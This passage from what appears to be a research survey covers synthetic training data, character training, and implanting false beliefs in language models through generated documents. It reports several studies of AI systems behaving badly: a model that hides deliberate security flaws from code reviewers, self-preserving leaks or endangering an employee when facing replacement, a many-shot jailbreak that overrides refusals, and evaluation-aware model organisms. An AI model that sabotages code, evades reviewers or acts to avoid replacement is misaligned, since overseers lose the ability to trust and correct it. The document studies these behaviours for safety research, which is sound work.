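| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B | 196 / 184 / 211 | 56.4 / 63.1 / 72.9 | 71.7 / 68.1 / 50.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | Mixtral | 148 / 290 / 313 | 55.5 / 67.7 / 79.4 | 65.2 / 70.3 / 43.2 |
| Five models | Llama 2 7B | 196 / 344 / 326 | 56.4 / 53.8 / 60.9 | 71.7 / 70.5 / 42.7 |
| Five models | Mixtral | 148 / 303 / 321 | 55.5 / 55.9 / 64.2 | 65.2 / 72.6 / 42.5 |

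The largest gain that Shimabucoro and colleagues report is a 116 per cent increase in length, for Mixtral trained on answers from five models. But training on randomly picked answers alone raised the length from 148 tokens to 303, and selection added only 18 more. For Llama 2 7B with five generators, random picks produced longer answers than deliberate selection did. Most of the effect on length was therefore passive, meaning it did not depend on selection. The toxicity results are much better evidence that selection works, because random picks changed the score by a few points in either direction while selection lowered it by 21 to 29.

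Mixtral's average on seven reasoning benchmarks fell from 70.2 to between 66.1 and 68.7 after training on selected answers, depending on the trait and the pool. Training on unselected answers from Llama 2 7B had already lowered it to 65.6, so the weaker generator probably caused more of the drop than the selection did. Llama 2 7B's average stayed within a point of its starting value. The researchers did not track how selecting for one trait affected the others. One of their examples shows why this matters. After training for low toxicity, a model given the start of a political rant replied that it could not provide profanity or insults. That refusal scores well on toxicity whether or not the user wanted a civil completion.

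### Selection and reinforcement learning on the same score

Selection works for scores that have no gradient because the developer uses them only to choose which text the target model trains on. The generator can be a closed commercial model, since the developer needs only its answers, not its weights or probabilities.

Suppose a generator admits ignorance about the medieval abbot in one answer out of twenty. Ten independent answers contain at least one admission with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If the scorer reliably picks an admission whenever there is one, admissions rise from 5 to 40 per cent of the training data in one round. The real gain is probably smaller, because candidates tend to be similar, especially under the beam search that Shimabucoro and colleagues used to produce their ten candidates. If the generator never admits ignorance, selection cannot add admissions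 to the training data, and the same limit applies to the curated retraining that Ferbach and colleagues analysed.

RL can optimise the same score. Shimabucoro and colleagues argue that selection is simpler and more stable, and that it needs neither a reward model nor a reference copy of the target model in memory. They did not test this comparison by running RL on their scores, and when the score is a program, RL doesn't need a reward model either, because it can call the same program. With selection, the developer generates ten answers to each of 52,000 prompts, discards nine tenths of the 520,000 answers, and does one ordinary SFT run. RL keeps generating and scoring answers throughout training, which takes more compute, but its later answers come from an improved model and can score well above the best of the first ten.

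That extra reach also makes RL easier to game. A length score favours padding under either method. With selection, though, even the most padded answer in the dataset is one the generator wrote within ten tries, so it is usually still readable. RL can keep adding padding as long as the score rises, unless a penalty for drifting from the starting model limits it. Selection also becomes easier to game over many rounds, because it acts like RLHF with an ever weaker penalty.

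### Character training from a written list

By 2025, researchers had expanded their aim from changing single scores to shaping an assistant's whole manner. AI companies call this character training, but they had published little about how they do it. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open implementation. They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, using eleven personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately misaligned ones.

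The process starts with about ten handwritten first-person statements, such as the humorous assistant's statement that it is not afraid of gentle teasing. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the list as an instruction and answers a set of prompts in character. The target model answers the same prompts without the list. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, then trains the target model to favour the in-character answers over its own.

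In the next stage, the target model generates its own training data. It writes 10,000 reflections on its character, such as a long encyclopedia-style biography, and holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. SFT on these 12,000 texts is meant to fill in details of the persona that the list leaves out.

Maiya and colleagues then tested whether the models would drop their personas when told to. They took 500 prompts and added one of eight instructions to stop any role-play and answer naturally. They used a separate classifier, trained to tell the eleven personas apart, to check whether the answers were still in character. Models given the list only as a prompt often reverted to a generic helpful assistant. Activation steering, which adds a direction to a model's internal activations while it runs, worked much better on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. The character-trained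 models did best on average.

In a further test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation, and the trained model had to continue after the user asked to hear more. The classifier's F1 score, on which 1 is perfect, shows how often the persona came back:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO, then self-written data | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

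The self-written data clearly helps here, but a single instruction or one out-of-character reply is mild pressure. None of these tests included further fine-tuning on contrary examples, which is how Baines and colleagues overrode the effect of their generated documents.

Maiya and colleagues report little loss of capability except for the misaligned persona, whose list includes an instruction to give subtly wrong advice. But Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to 47.4 with the loving persona and to 47.9 with the one devoted to human flourishing. The same two models gained more than ten points on a test of commonsense reasoning. GLM 4.5 Air served both as the teacher and as the judge of whether answers were coherent, so its judgments may reflect preference leakage, a judge's bias towards models trained on its own output.

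### Predicting a trait shift before training

Training a model and then testing it for side effects is slow, and several studies from 2026 try to predict the side effects before training. One approach uses persona vectors, which date from 2025. To build one, a researcher runs a model on answers that show a trait and on answers that show its opposite, averages the internal activations for each group at a chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's activation space. If two traits have similar directions, training on one should also raise the other.

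Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested this with 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For each of 49 values, they fine-tuned four base models, once with DPO on 4,000 pairs of answers and once with SFT on generated answers to about 5,000 prompts. They then ran the models through 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. They scored the effect of one value on another as the share of the remaining gap to 100 per cent that training closes. For example, if a model sides with candour 60 per cent of the time and training on humility raises this to 70 per cent, training has closed a quarter of the 40-point gap, so the score is 0.25.

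Similarity between the values' written descriptions predicted almost none of these side effects, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best activation-based methods reached 0.45, and the maximum for a symmetric predictor is about 0.89. That is useful for deciding which side effects to check first, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Liu and colleagues built the vectors from generic examples of each value, so their test predicts the effect of training on humility in general and would miss a flaw in a particular humility dataset. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because it treats the vectors as a summary of how a model represents a trait and leaves the underlying mechanism open.

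Another approach is to have a model read the training data. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would make a failure such as sycophancy or deception more common. In their method, one model inspects the dataset for harmful patterns, and another rates how strongly these patterns encourage each failure. A simple statistical model then combines the ratings with how often each failure usually appears and how prone the target model already is to it.

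This method reached an AUROC of 0.80 on stronger models and unseen datasets. AUROC is the chance that a forecaster ranks a random case where the failure increased above a random case where it didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Frontier models that received only a sample of the data and a question scored between 0.48 and 0.65. When Chen and colleagues gave one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, the same four signals their method uses, it reached 0.785. This suggests that extracting the relevant signals from a dataset is harder for models than ranking the cases afterwards.

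Once a model has finished training, its behaviour in one domain predicts a good deal about the others. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to be unsafe or sycophantic in a single field, such as medical advice, and measured the trait elsewhere. The two rates followed the relation

probit(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β · probit(rate in the trained field),

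where the probit function stretches out differences near 0 and 100 per cent. For sycophancy the line was close to equality, so a model that flattered users in 80 per cent of legal answers would do so in about 80 per cent of financial ones. Unsafe advice spread less completely. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the same line, which means that weakening the spread also weakened the trait where the developer wanted it. Training only the last three layers did better, giving a slope β of 0.37 from medical to do-it-yourself advice, compared with 0.63 for the first three.

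Suppressing a trait while training on data that shows it is also hard. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), fine-tuning on trait data raised the trait from 4–34 per cent to 89–100 per cent. Preventative steering adds the persona vector to the activations during training to reduce how much the weights shift towards the trait. It suppressed the trait only partly, and each setting was run only once.

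### Generators with steered activations

Researchers can also add such a vector to the generator to get text that prompting alone rarely produces. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*. They needed toxic, sycophantic, hallucinated and unfaithful answers to train safety classifiers, and well-trained assistants now produce few of them. They estimated each vector v from 128 pairs of good and bad answers. At each step of generation, they replaced the generator's internal state h with h + λv, where λ sets the strength of the steering. The generators were OLMo 2 models with 7 and 32 billion weights.

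Diversity fell as λ rose. Data from steered generators still trained a better classifier than prompted data for three of the four traits, but only 41 of the 136 configurations beat prompting. The successful configurations produced coherent, varied text that clearly showed the trait. Deshpande and colleagues recommend tuning for the harmonic mean of these three qualities, which drops sharply when any one score is low. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25.

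The experiment trained a classifier on this data to flag bad answers, so it did not test whether an assistant would pick up the trait or keep it under pressure. Maiya and colleagues' results suggest that the quality of such text might be poor. When they steered assistants directly, the answers were often exaggerated, and a judge found the character-trained models more coherent than the steered ones in 78 to 94 per cent of comparisons.

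### Measured traits and learned values

A change in any of these scores shows that the model now writes differently, but it is weaker evidence that the model has learned a value. Maiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks where to buy steroids. The original Llama refuses in one sentence. The sarcastic version jokes about the user becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, the poetic one talks about rivers carving stone, and the caring one gently suggests healthier approaches, but they all refuse too. The classifier can easily tell these personas apart, but the original model had learned to refuse such requests before character training began.

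The conflict scenarios of Liu and colleagues come closer to testing values because each choice involves a trade-off, though the model still only chooses between two written actions. Chen and colleagues found a clearer benefit from filtering training data on that kind of test than in open conversation. They used their forecasts to remove suspect examples from UltraChat, a public chat dataset, and fine-tuned four models on the rest. On multiple-choice questions about misaligned behaviour, the filtered data did best or tied for best on every model. They then audited GPT-4.1 with Petri, a tool that probes a model through simulated conversations. Fine-tuning raised its misalignment score by 0.09 with the filtered data and by 0.13 with the full set, and the error bars overlapped.

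## Experiments that implant beliefs with generated documents

A factual belief is easier to check than a value, because a researcher can pick a false claim and see whether the trained model acts on it. Most of these experiments use synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains the model on generated documents that treat the claim as true. A common test claim is that cakes should be baked at 450°F, although the usual temperature is 350°F.

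Meinke and Evans's weak results with plain statements gave little reason to expect SDF to work. But their training data also contained demonstrations that conflicted with the statements, whereas SDF only has to overcome what the model learned in pretraining. SDF also uses much more text, in many more forms.

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons for making a model believe something false. Model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it, often need particular beliefs about their own situation. False beliefs could also overwrite dangerous knowledge, or tempt a misaligned model into revealing its misalignment. Wang and colleagues count a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in a wide range of contexts. They leave open whether language models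 have beliefs in any fuller sense.

### From one description to a training corpus

The pipeline expands a single description into a large corpus:

1. The researchers prepare a universe context, a description of a world in which the claim is true. It runs to several paragraphs and includes background, supporting reasons and consequences. These settle questions that a bare claim leaves open, such as whether a year would still have the same length if gravity followed an inverse cube law.
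2. A model condenses the universe context into a list of key facts.
3. For each key fact, the model lists types of document that might mention it, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers.
4. For each type, it proposes specific documents. For the cake claim, one idea might be a trade magazine's guide to insulating bakery ovens.
5. It writes one or more drafts for each idea.
6. It criticises each draft and rewrites it, to remove contradictions and make the text more realistic.
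7. The target model trains on the finished documents with the next-token loss.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) expanded 11 key facts into a corpus of 164,470 documents. The facts came from a universe context about a fictional company whose models add a section sign to their answers whenever they believe someone is testing them. Each fact had 75 document types, and each type had 40 ideas, for a total of 33,000 ideas. GPT-4.1 wrote up to ten documents for each idea. The final corpus had about five documents per idea and roughly 90 million tokens.

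Smaller corpora can be enough. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) usually generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, which cost about $80 per claim with Claude 3.5 Haiku or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a short tag at the start of every synthetic document. The tag is excluded from the loss, so the model learns the text that follows without learning to produce the tag. Both additions are meant to stop the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations.

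The documents look like pretraining data, but the target model has usually already been instruction-tuned. Researchers train it on the documents and then question it as they would an ordinary chat assistant.

### Plausible and implausible claims

Wang and colleagues tested twelve false claims in three groups. Four concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as a $5 billion Gateway project in place of the real $500 billion Stargate project. Four concerned earlier events, such as a judge upholding Elon Musk's Tesla pay package, when the judge had actually struck it down. The last four were egregious, such as the claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are. They mainly tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, and repeated the tests on Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini and a 70-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek's R1.

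The experiments used four tests of belief. In the first, the model answered multiple-choice questions about details of the false claim. In the second, it chose between the false version and the true one. In the third, it answered open questions, and a second model judged which version each answer fitted. In the fourth and hardest test, the model saw both universe contexts and had to work out which was more likely to be true.

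The trained models favoured the false version on the first three tests in every group. On the hardest test, belief fell steadily as the claims became less plausible. After training on documents about inverse cube gravity, Haiku used the false law to solve a physics problem but identified it as wrong when given the two accounts side by side.

The high scores for recent events are partly misleading. Wang and colleagues picked newsworthy events that were surprising, so even before training the model sometimes preferred the false version. Models also refused to answer many open questions about events on both sides of the cutoff, about 50 per cent before training and 20 per cent after it, and the scores exclude these refusals.

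In one application, the researchers trained the model on wrong instructions for four dangerous tasks, including making ricin and methamphetamine. The model still refused such requests. When they overcame its refusals with a prompt containing 400 examples of compliance, it almost always gave the wrong instructions. Its general capabilities stayed about the same, but its score on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, fell from 0.96 to 0.90.

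Wang and colleagues advise caution about using SDF on deployed models. Current models often express discomfort at learning false information, and widespread use of SDF could make later models distrust true statements from people. They recommend that developers who do use it tell the model that it has been through SDF, even without naming the false claims.

### Depth of belief

Slocum and colleagues wanted to know whether such a belief works like ordinary knowledge or only appears when someone asks about it directly. They measured its depth in three ways:

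- generality, whether the model uses the claim in related tasks and reasoning;
- robustness, whether the claim survives the model's own scrutiny and outside challenge;
- internal representation, whether the model's activations for the claim resemble those for things it knows to be true.

The researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and compared SDF with prompting and direct editing. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts, making them as convincing as it could, and the researchers kept the best one for each claim. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights to replace one association with another, such as Paris with Rome as the capital of France. AlphaEdit works on short statements, so they had to break each universe context into single sentences.

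The claim never appears in the generality tests. For the cake claim, the model is given separate tasks: writing code for a smart oven, answering a question about heat safety in commercial bakeries, and roughly estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on the oven temperature because heat affects how long ovens last. Prompted models and SDF models both used the false temperature in such tasks, while edited models mostly didn't. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge carried over to practical tasks much less well.

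When challenged, prompted models often gave up the claim, while SDF models kept most of their implanted beliefs and sometimes argued back by citing details from the universe context. The researchers used three kinds of challenge. In the first, they told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. In the second, they asked it to find the errors in a text that asserted the claim. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the claim for four turns and pointed out contradictions.

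Slocum and colleagues also implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and tried four ways of making it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens. None consistently weakened the model's belief in the claims. In one reasoning trace, 350°F appears as common advice for cakes, but the model still answers 450°F, the implanted figure. Models switched between the false claim and the true one partway through their reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. Longer reasoning may have had little effect because reasoning training rewards solving problems but rarely rewards questioning the model's existing beliefs.

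To test internal representation, the researchers trained a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's activations) to tell true statements of general knowledge from false ones, then applied it to the implanted claims. After either prompting or SDF, the probe usually classified the false version as true and the true version as false, except for the most egregious claims. This result is weak evidence of a deep belief, because prompted models also produce it and then abandon the claim in an argument.

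A stricter test looked for any linear signal that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and the test also included 20 topics on which they had not trained the model. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. Without the true implanted claims, the probe could learn to detect synthetic training instead of falsehood.

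| Type of claim | Example | Under challenge after SDF | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Belief mostly held | Missed every claim |
| Earlier event | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Belief mostly held | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Belief mostly held | Detected the claims |
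| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Belief often gave way | Detected the claims |

The probe's ability to detect an implanted belief doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. Slocum and colleagues found that the probe responded partly to how ordinary a statement seemed. The synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than normal web text, and the probe may have responded to that difference.

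Success was also fairly predictable from a claim's plausibility. The probability that the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions explained about 60 per cent of the variation in most belief scores. The model's ratings of the claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted success less well. A developer can therefore estimate how hard a claim will be to implant before generating any documents, though the estimate is rough because it is based on only 24 claims.

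### Consistency, repetition and realism

To find out which qualities of a document matter, Slocum and colleagues began with a poor corpus. Some of its documents contradicted the universe context, others mentioned the claim only vaguely, and some contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then had Claude revise the corpus several times, each time focusing on a different quality. Belief rose substantially when the revisions made the documents agree with the universe context or state the claim more directly. Making the documents more realistic had much less effect.

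The next-token loss suggests why. Suppose that half the documents give the oven temperature as 450°F and half as 425°F, with nothing in the text to show which is coming. The model minimizes its loss by giving each number a probability of 50 per cent, which still leaves a loss of about 0.69 wherever the temperature appears. If every document gives 450°F, the model can bring that loss close to zero by learning one number. A leftover placeholder adds some loss but doesn't train the model toward a different temperature.

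Wang and colleagues first reported that critiquing and revising the generated documents greatly strengthened the trained model's belief. In June 2025 they discovered that the model writing the drafts had never received the universe context, so the drafts sometimes contradicted it. After they fixed this, revision helped more modestly, which suggests that much of the original gain had probably come from restoring consistency. In a later study, Slocum and colleagues found that one round of revision helped, but a second did nothing or slightly weakened belief.

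Belief stayed about the same whether the documents cited real institutions to seem authoritative, cited invented ones or cited none. Replacing technical language with everyday words lowered some scores, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

Training on more varied documents helps a model apply an implanted belief more generally. Slocum and colleagues kept the corpus at 40,000 documents and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. The model trained on these paraphrases did just as well on direct questions as models trained on more varied documents, but much worse on questions about indirect consequences, a difference that a developer would miss by testing only direct questions.

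Belief usually appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. Repeating a smaller set many times worked as well as generating new text for plausible claims, but not for implausible ones. One claim was that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment telling them to ignore it. Belief in it fell from 80 to 50 per cent when the researchers used 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000 for the same amount of training.

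Generated conversations can also implant beliefs. They worked as well as documents when the training loss covered both the user's and the assistant's words, but less well when it covered only the assistant's. Developers who teach a model its constitution face the same choice between documents and conversations. Using conversations let Slocum and colleagues test the GPT-4.1 family, whose fine-tuning service doesn't accept plain documents. The largest of these models adopted the false claims most strongly. Across open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, belief in the claims stayed level or rose with model size.

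### Beliefs conditioned on a prompt

Standard SDF needs a new corpus and a new training run for every set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe any claim placed in a marked field of its prompt. Their method, prompt-conditioned SDF, pairs a claim in that field with a document that assumes the claim is true in each training example. The loss covers only the document.

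Their main model was Qwen3-8B, trained on almost 500,000 documents about 1,025 claims. Some of the claims were true, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat every claim in the field as false. They also added ordinary requests with the field missing, empty or filled with an irrelevant claim, to teach the model not to mention the claim where it was irrelevant. All the tests used claims that were new to the model.

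Sutradhar and Roger used a strict test for belief: an answer had to follow the claim without citing the prompt as the source, even in the model's reasoning. On simple questions, the original model passed 9 per cent of the time. Training on 100 claims raised this to 65 per cent, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86 per cent. On questions about consequences and rough estimates, the main model came close to models trained on the claim itself with standard SDF. The exception was claims about events after the training data ended, which the main model often attributed to the prompt.

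When challenged, the prompt-conditioned model abandoned claims more often than the standard SDF models did, but less often than the original model with the same claim in its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger asked the model about a claim, then told it that reliable sources disagreed and asked it to reconsider. In the next turn, they said that authoritative references stated the opposite. Each standard SDF model had trained on 10,000 documents about its one claim, which may have given it more detail to support that claim.

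The researchers then used RL to reward answers that followed the claim and never mentioned the prompt. This raised belief in the multi-turn test, though not to the level of standard SDF, and slightly lowered belief on questions that assumed the true version. The reward is almost the same as the measure of belief, so the model may have learned to hide the claim's source without believing the claim any more.

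Results with a larger model add to the doubt. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 claims, Qwen3.6-27B followed them about 90 per cent of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20 per cent of cases, so most of its apparent belief came from following the prompt. Standard SDF did not show this weakness in larger models.

### Effects beyond the implanted claim

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) can make a model bring up a subject too often. Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had shown strong trial results and won unanimous approval. When they asked how regulators evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases, the model offered Relyvrio as an example. Adding web pages and the tag greatly reduced these mentions but did not eliminate them. Asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted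 claim. The training also left traces in the model's activations on unrelated text.

This tendency doesn't depend on whether the model treats the claim as true. Slocum and colleagues told models that their recent training had contained either a false claim or a true one, and asked them to identify it. The models named the implanted subject at similar rates in both cases.

A related problem is negation neglect, in which a model fails to learn that its training text denies a claim. For example, a 500-token article debunking the advice to bake cakes at 450°F might use only ten tokens, or 2 per cent of those in the loss, to express the denial. The model can reduce its loss on nearly all the others by learning to associate cakes with 450°F. The loss gives "not" no special weight, although the word reverses the meaning of the sentence. To correct a false belief, a developer may therefore do better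 to generate documents that state the true version directly than documents that repeat the false version to deny it.

Training on false claims may also affect how a model represents truth in general. In *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, Llama 3 models were trained on three of the egregious claims from Wang and colleagues' study, which made true and false statements harder to separate with a linear probe. Sutradhar and Roger found a similar problem when they measured how likely a model was to call an entity real. Standard SDF weakened the distinction between real and invented entities, while prompt-conditioned SDF preserved most of it. Ordinary capability benchmarks showed neither effect, so developers have to test for them separately.

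### Recitation, role-play and belief

The generality tests do little to rule out the possibility that an SDF model has learned to play a character from the fictional world in its training documents and still represents the truth. Prompted models also apply the false oven temperature to code and maintenance budgets, yet they drop it when challenged. The tests do provide evidence that the SDF model isn't simply reciting its training documents, since these contain neither the code nor the budget it has to produce.

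Slocum and colleagues tested role-play more directly by telling a model without SDF training to pretend that the universe context was true. It did well on direct and multiple-choice questions. When they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning, its scores dropped sharply, whereas the SDF models mostly kept theirs. SDF therefore does more than an instruction to pretend, but the result doesn't rule out a more persistent kind of role-play that continues even when the model is told to be honest.

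Evidence from inside the models is mixed. Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they make more likely in the output. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared while the model processed an answer that followed the claim. These words were prominent in the original model but not in the prompt-conditioned one, where a false claim looked much like a true one. In a standard SDF model, the words were also not prominent for the implanted claim, but they still appeared for other false claims. However, the lens would miss doubt that the model represents in some other way. The stricter probe that Slocum and colleagues used also responded partly to features associated with hypothetical scenarios, as one would expect if the model treated some implanted claims as fiction.

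*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which partly replicates the work of Wang and colleagues, argues that measurement is the core problem, because language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of single, crisp beliefs. This fits the case of the model that calculated with an inverse cube law of gravity and then rejected that law, as well as an experiment in which Wang and colleagues tried to catch a model inserting security flaws into code.

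The researchers instructed the model to hide the flaws, and implanted the claim that reviewers skip any code after an "ignore" comment. The model sometimes added such comments, which would make its sabotage easy to find. The method worked even though the model almost always recognised that the claim was false when it compared it with the truth. Putting the claim in the system prompt also worked, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer SDF for this purpose.

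Other uses require implanted beliefs to withstand attack. For example, a model that has learned wrong instructions for making a poison must not recover the right ones when an attacker argues with it or trains it further. As a harder test for such cases, Wang and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the model to distinguish its implanted false beliefs from its true ones and checking whether it still fails to tell them apart. The stricter probe is a limited version of this test because it reads the activations without changing the model, and it already detects the less plausible claims. Fine-tuning can use much more of what the network has stored, so it might expose even the claims that the probe missed.

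## Experiments that shape values before fine-tuning

Developers also use generated documents to influence a model's motives. Demonstrations alone are often consistent with several motives, a problem researchers call underspecification. An assistant trained to refuse every request for help with fraud may have learned to protect victims, to protect the developer from lawsuits or to avoid anything that mentions money. These motives lead to different behavior only in new situations, such as when a victim asks how the scam that emptied her account worked.

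Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of what documents could add. For two motives a and b and a set of demonstrations D, the odds after training are

P(a | D) / P(b | D) = [P(D | a) / P(D | b)] × [P(a) / P(b)].

If both motives predict the demonstrations equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the demonstrations don't change the odds. Alignment midtraining is meant to change the starting odds. It trains the model on documents about how an AI should or does behave, between pretraining and assistant fine-tuning.

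Neural networks don't apply Bayes' rule exactly, but the rule suggests that documents should matter most when the demonstrations fit more than one motive, and that a few demonstrations that fit only one motive should quickly outweigh the documents. For example, if each conflicting demonstration is ten times as likely under b as under a, three of them reduce starting odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a to even odds.

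### Documents about aligned and misaligned AIs

*Alignment Pretraining* tests whether what the training text says about AI affects how likely a model is to act misaligned before fine-tuning. It compares four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model had ordinary data, and another had data from which a blocklist removed most discussion of AI, about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. The other two had the ordinary data plus about 1 per cent of generated documents about AIs facing high-stakes choices. The AIs took the misaligned action in one set of documents and the aligned action in the other.

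The test has 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. One of them is misaligned but, like avoiding shutdown, useful for almost any goal. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to its own values. The researchers generated matching documents for the 2,671 questions based on articles, about 2,800 per question in each direction, but none for the 1,503 questions based on textbooks.

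| Training data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45 to 9 per cent is weak evidence of a change in values, because the model was trained on thousands of documents about scenarios like each one in the test. The fall from 40 to 6 per cent is better evidence. But the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, so the trained model may have learned to recognise the kind of option that AIs in the documents choose.

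Documents about misaligned AIs had little effect overall, and none on questions without matching documents. The evidence for the claim that gloomy writing about AI makes models misaligned therefore comes mainly from the filtered model. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The researchers point out that their positive documents often show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, while the filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about such decisions.

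All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on positive documents chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary data. But the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs was also less misaligned than the ordinary one, the opposite of what the self-fulfilling account predicts. The researchers suggest that early exposure to a bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target.

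The documents can be added late in training. When the researchers added 500 million tokens of them in the final 1 per cent of base-model training, the post-trained model chose the misaligned action 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent when they added roughly ten times as many tokens throughout training. A developer could therefore use the method on an existing base model. The method lowered the average score on seven capability benchmarks from 0.49 to between 0.45 and 0.47.

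Each condition had one training run, and the post-training did not include RL. The models were too small to be tested on using tools or carrying out a plan, so the scores measure only which of two written actions a model picks. The documents also did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model misaligned more generally.

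### Model spec midtraining

The positive documents in that study describe good behaviour in general. Li and colleagues tested whether documents can determine which particular motive a model learns when the demonstrations fit more than one. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on conversations in which the assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Either a taste for affordable things or a taste for American things would explain these preferences. Before the fine-tuning, they trained one copy of the base model on documents about a specification that explained the preferences by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained them by American values.

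Both copies then trained on the same cheese conversations. The first came to prefer cheaper items in fields such as art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed less of either value.

Documents that praise American values might make a model more pro-American whatever it learns about cheese. Baines and colleagues checked for this when they repeated the experiment on six models. For a score T, they computed

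T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither).

Suppose that 40 per cent of answers are pro-American with neither kind of training, 40 per cent with cheese training alone and 60 per cent with document training alone. The combination then has to exceed 60 per cent to suggest that the documents changed what the model learned from the cheese training. Testing two values on six models gave twelve comparisons. Six showed a clear positive effect, one was marginal and five showed no significant effect. On Llama, the effect was 16 points for American values and absent for affordability. The effect seems to depend a good deal on the model and the value, although these were single runs, whereas Li and colleagues averaged over four.

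Li and colleagues also tried the method on an agentic misalignment evaluation. The model works as a company's email agent, reads messages indicating that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by leaking confidential information or endangering an employee. The specification explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that ends justify means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were single-turn conversations, very different from the test's long tasks with tools.

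Their strongest baseline was trained without the documents, on demonstrations that included the model's reasoning. Baines and colleagues later ran the same evaluation on the released models, and the table shows both sets of results.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, reported / re-measured | Qwen3-32B, reported / re-measured |
|---|---|---|
| General instruction data only | 68% / 67% | 54% / 51% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 48% / 48% | 14% / 14% |
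| Documents, then demonstrations with reasoning | 5% / 3% | 7% / 11% |

The gain on Qwen2.5 was still large when re-measured. On Qwen3, the re-measured advantage over the baseline is only three points, so most of the improvement on Qwen3 comes from the demonstrations.

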